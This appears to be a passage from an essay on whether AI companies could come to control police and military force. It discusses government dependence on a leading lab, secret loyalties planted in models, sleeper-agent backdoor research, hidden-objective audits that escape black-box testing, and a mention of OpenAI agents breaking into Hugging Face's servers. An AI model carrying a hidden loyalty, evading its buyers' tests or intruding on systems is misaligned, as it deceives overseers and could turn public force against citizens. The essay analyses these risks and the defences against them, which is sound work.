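Ajeya Cotra, who studies the risks of advanced AI, argues on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that governments might lose the ability to switch. She expects police to need AI to deal with criminals who have AI, just as they need cars to catch criminals who have cars. Software developers already rely on AI to find and fix flaws quickly enough. If drones could hunt down anyone anywhere, AI-run surveillance and police drones might be the only way to keep murder under control. Armies would need AI to face other armies that had it.

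A government could need AI without depending on any one company, so the argument also requires a wide gap between the best system and the next. The leading companies are now within a few months of one another. But Cotra points out that if AI starts to do most AI research, the same few months could mean a much larger gap in capability. If the leader is three months ahead when AI makes research ten times faster, its lead would equal two and a half years of progress at the old pace, and competitors' systems might be unable to defend against the leader's.

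The police and the army would then rely entirely on that company. Cotra writes that if it had trained its AI to follow its own values or its chief executive's orders, the government would in effect be run by foreign double agents. She adds that the company might instead keep its best AI to itself and build its own force, as in Forethought's scenario.

Borrowing would probably be cheaper than building. In the invented cost example, a private force of cheap, loyal machines costs $3m a year before counting any punishment by the state. If the police had the same machines, their fees might fall to $0.8m. Suppose the police also depended so heavily on the company that they refused only one request in 50, instead of one in five. The expected loss from refusals would be $1m, so borrowing would cost $1.8m in all, less than building even if the state never punished private armies. Borrowing would stay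 cheaper as long as the police refused fewer than about 4.4% of requests.

Ordinary firms could also benefit, though less dramatically. Minnesota sheriffs charged Enbridge roughly $430 per officer for a day at a protest. If police robots cost $1 an hour, an eight-hour shift would cost $8, and a county would have little need for a pipeline company's money. Sending the police would then depend mainly on whether officials wanted to, so firms would have more reason to spend money on influencing them. There would also be fewer human officers who might refuse to go.

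A weakness in the argument is that a supplier doesn't control what it has sold. Anthropic cannot see what the military asks Claude, change a model once it is installed or switch it off. It could only refuse to supply the next one. Colorado's mine companies had similar leverage over a governor who needed their money to pay his troops. But when Anthropic openly used its position to insist on two limits, the Pentagon took the work elsewhere. A company could direct public force only if the government had no other supplier or the company could control its systems after the sale.

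### Systems with a secret loyalty

An AI system with a secret loyalty to the company that sold it would provide that control. It might work as the police intended in almost every case, but overlook crimes by the company's managers or direct patrols towards protesters at the company's gates. The company would own no weapons, and every officer involved would believe he was following lawful orders.

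The Pentagon said it feared something close to this from Anthropic. Michael wrote that a "black box" might hide biases or backdoors, and government lawyers suggested that the company could secretly change a model's behaviour before delivering it. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had done so or meant to, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model of its kind. That concession offers limited reassurance, because it means officials couldn't rule out a secret loyalty in a competitor's model either.

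The technique is at least partly feasible. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and code with security holes when told it was 2024. The behaviour persisted through the usual safety training. But making a model misbehave at a simple signal is much easier than giving it a lasting loyalty that it applies sensibly in situations nobody foresaw.

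A company that wanted to direct public force in this way would have to meet several conditions.

- The few people who planted the loyalty would have to hide it from colleagues, who can read training data and talk to reporters.
- It would have to survive the buyer's tests and stay hidden through years of ordinary use.
- The state would have to let the system make or strongly shape decisions about force, with few people able to overrule it.
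- The system would need to know what the company wanted. On a sealed military network it might have to rely on general instructions from its training, or on a signal hidden in material that it was likely to read.

Automation makes the first condition easier to meet. Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups points out that an AI that does a company's research could pass a secret loyalty on to the systems it helps build, so conspirators would need to plant it only once. The third condition depends on governments, and in much of what armies use AI for today, such as analysing intelligence, people still make the decisions.

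### Rivals, tests and the law

The simplest protection is to buy from several companies. If one company's model proposes an arrest or an attack and another company's model has to check it, a conspirator must corrupt both. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that he had "many other vendors to choose from", and he was right. But Cotra notes that it is hard to keep several companies equally capable, and that a closer race leaves each with less time to make its systems safe. In her scenario, a weaker rival's model might also fail to understand what the leading company's model was doing.

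Her first proposal is therefore to make companies sell any model they use internally to anyone who wants it. This would prevent a company from keeping its best AI to itself. It would do nothing about a secret loyalty, which would reach more customers. It also conflicts with keeping dangerous models from most people, as Anthropic does by restricting Mythos to organisations it has vetted.

Independent testers could look for hidden loyalties, and they have had some success. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams found it, but the fourth, which could only question the model as a customer would, without access to its internal workings or training data, did not. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each Claude model before they use it, but Lin's account suggests that they mostly give it realistic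 tasks and compare its answers with those of other models and people. A model with a secret loyalty could pass such tests if none of the tasks involved its maker's interests.

Cotra's second proposal would require companies to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, and to have internal controls that stop a chief executive from secretly changing this. An outside body would have to verify both the training and the controls. Such a model would refuse illegal orders, like the law-abiding AI systems that Forethought recommends, and it might report a manager who asked it to hide evidence.

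Training AI to obey the law would do much less to stop a firm from borrowing state force in the usual ways. Enbridge's payments to the Minnesota police were lawful, so a police robot trained this way would still have gone to the pump station with the officers. Amodei's objection to mass surveillance was that much of it may already be legal. Such training protects people only from what the law forbids, and firms with enough influence can help write the law.

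### Who guards the AI companies now

AI companies rely on public police, licensed guards and federal agencies. San Francisco police arrested protesters who blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices in February 2025. That November, OpenAI told employees in the city to stay indoors after a reported threat, and the police responded. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a suspect outside the company's headquarters soon afterwards, and federal prosecutors charged him.

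The companies also pay for bodyguards and for guards at their offices and data centres. Meta spent about $27m protecting Mark Zuckerberg in 2024, more than Freeport spent the next year on support for the soldiers and police around its Papuan mine. But such guards mostly watch doors and protect individuals, and the companies call the authorities for arrests and criminal investigations, as Hugging Face did when OpenAI's agents broke into its servers.

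AI companies would need even more help against a foreign government. RAND, an American research institute, said in 2024 that they would probably need help from the national security agencies to protect their models from the most capable state hackers. In March 2026, drones damaged Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during the war with Iran. Amazon had no air defences of its own and depended on those of the host countries.

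All this fits the older pattern, but it is an easy test because these companies mostly operate where the police come when called, and none is known to have needed several hundred armed people at short notice. They also rely on the police at a time when guards and soldiers are still human, and they might choose differently if machines could do the work.
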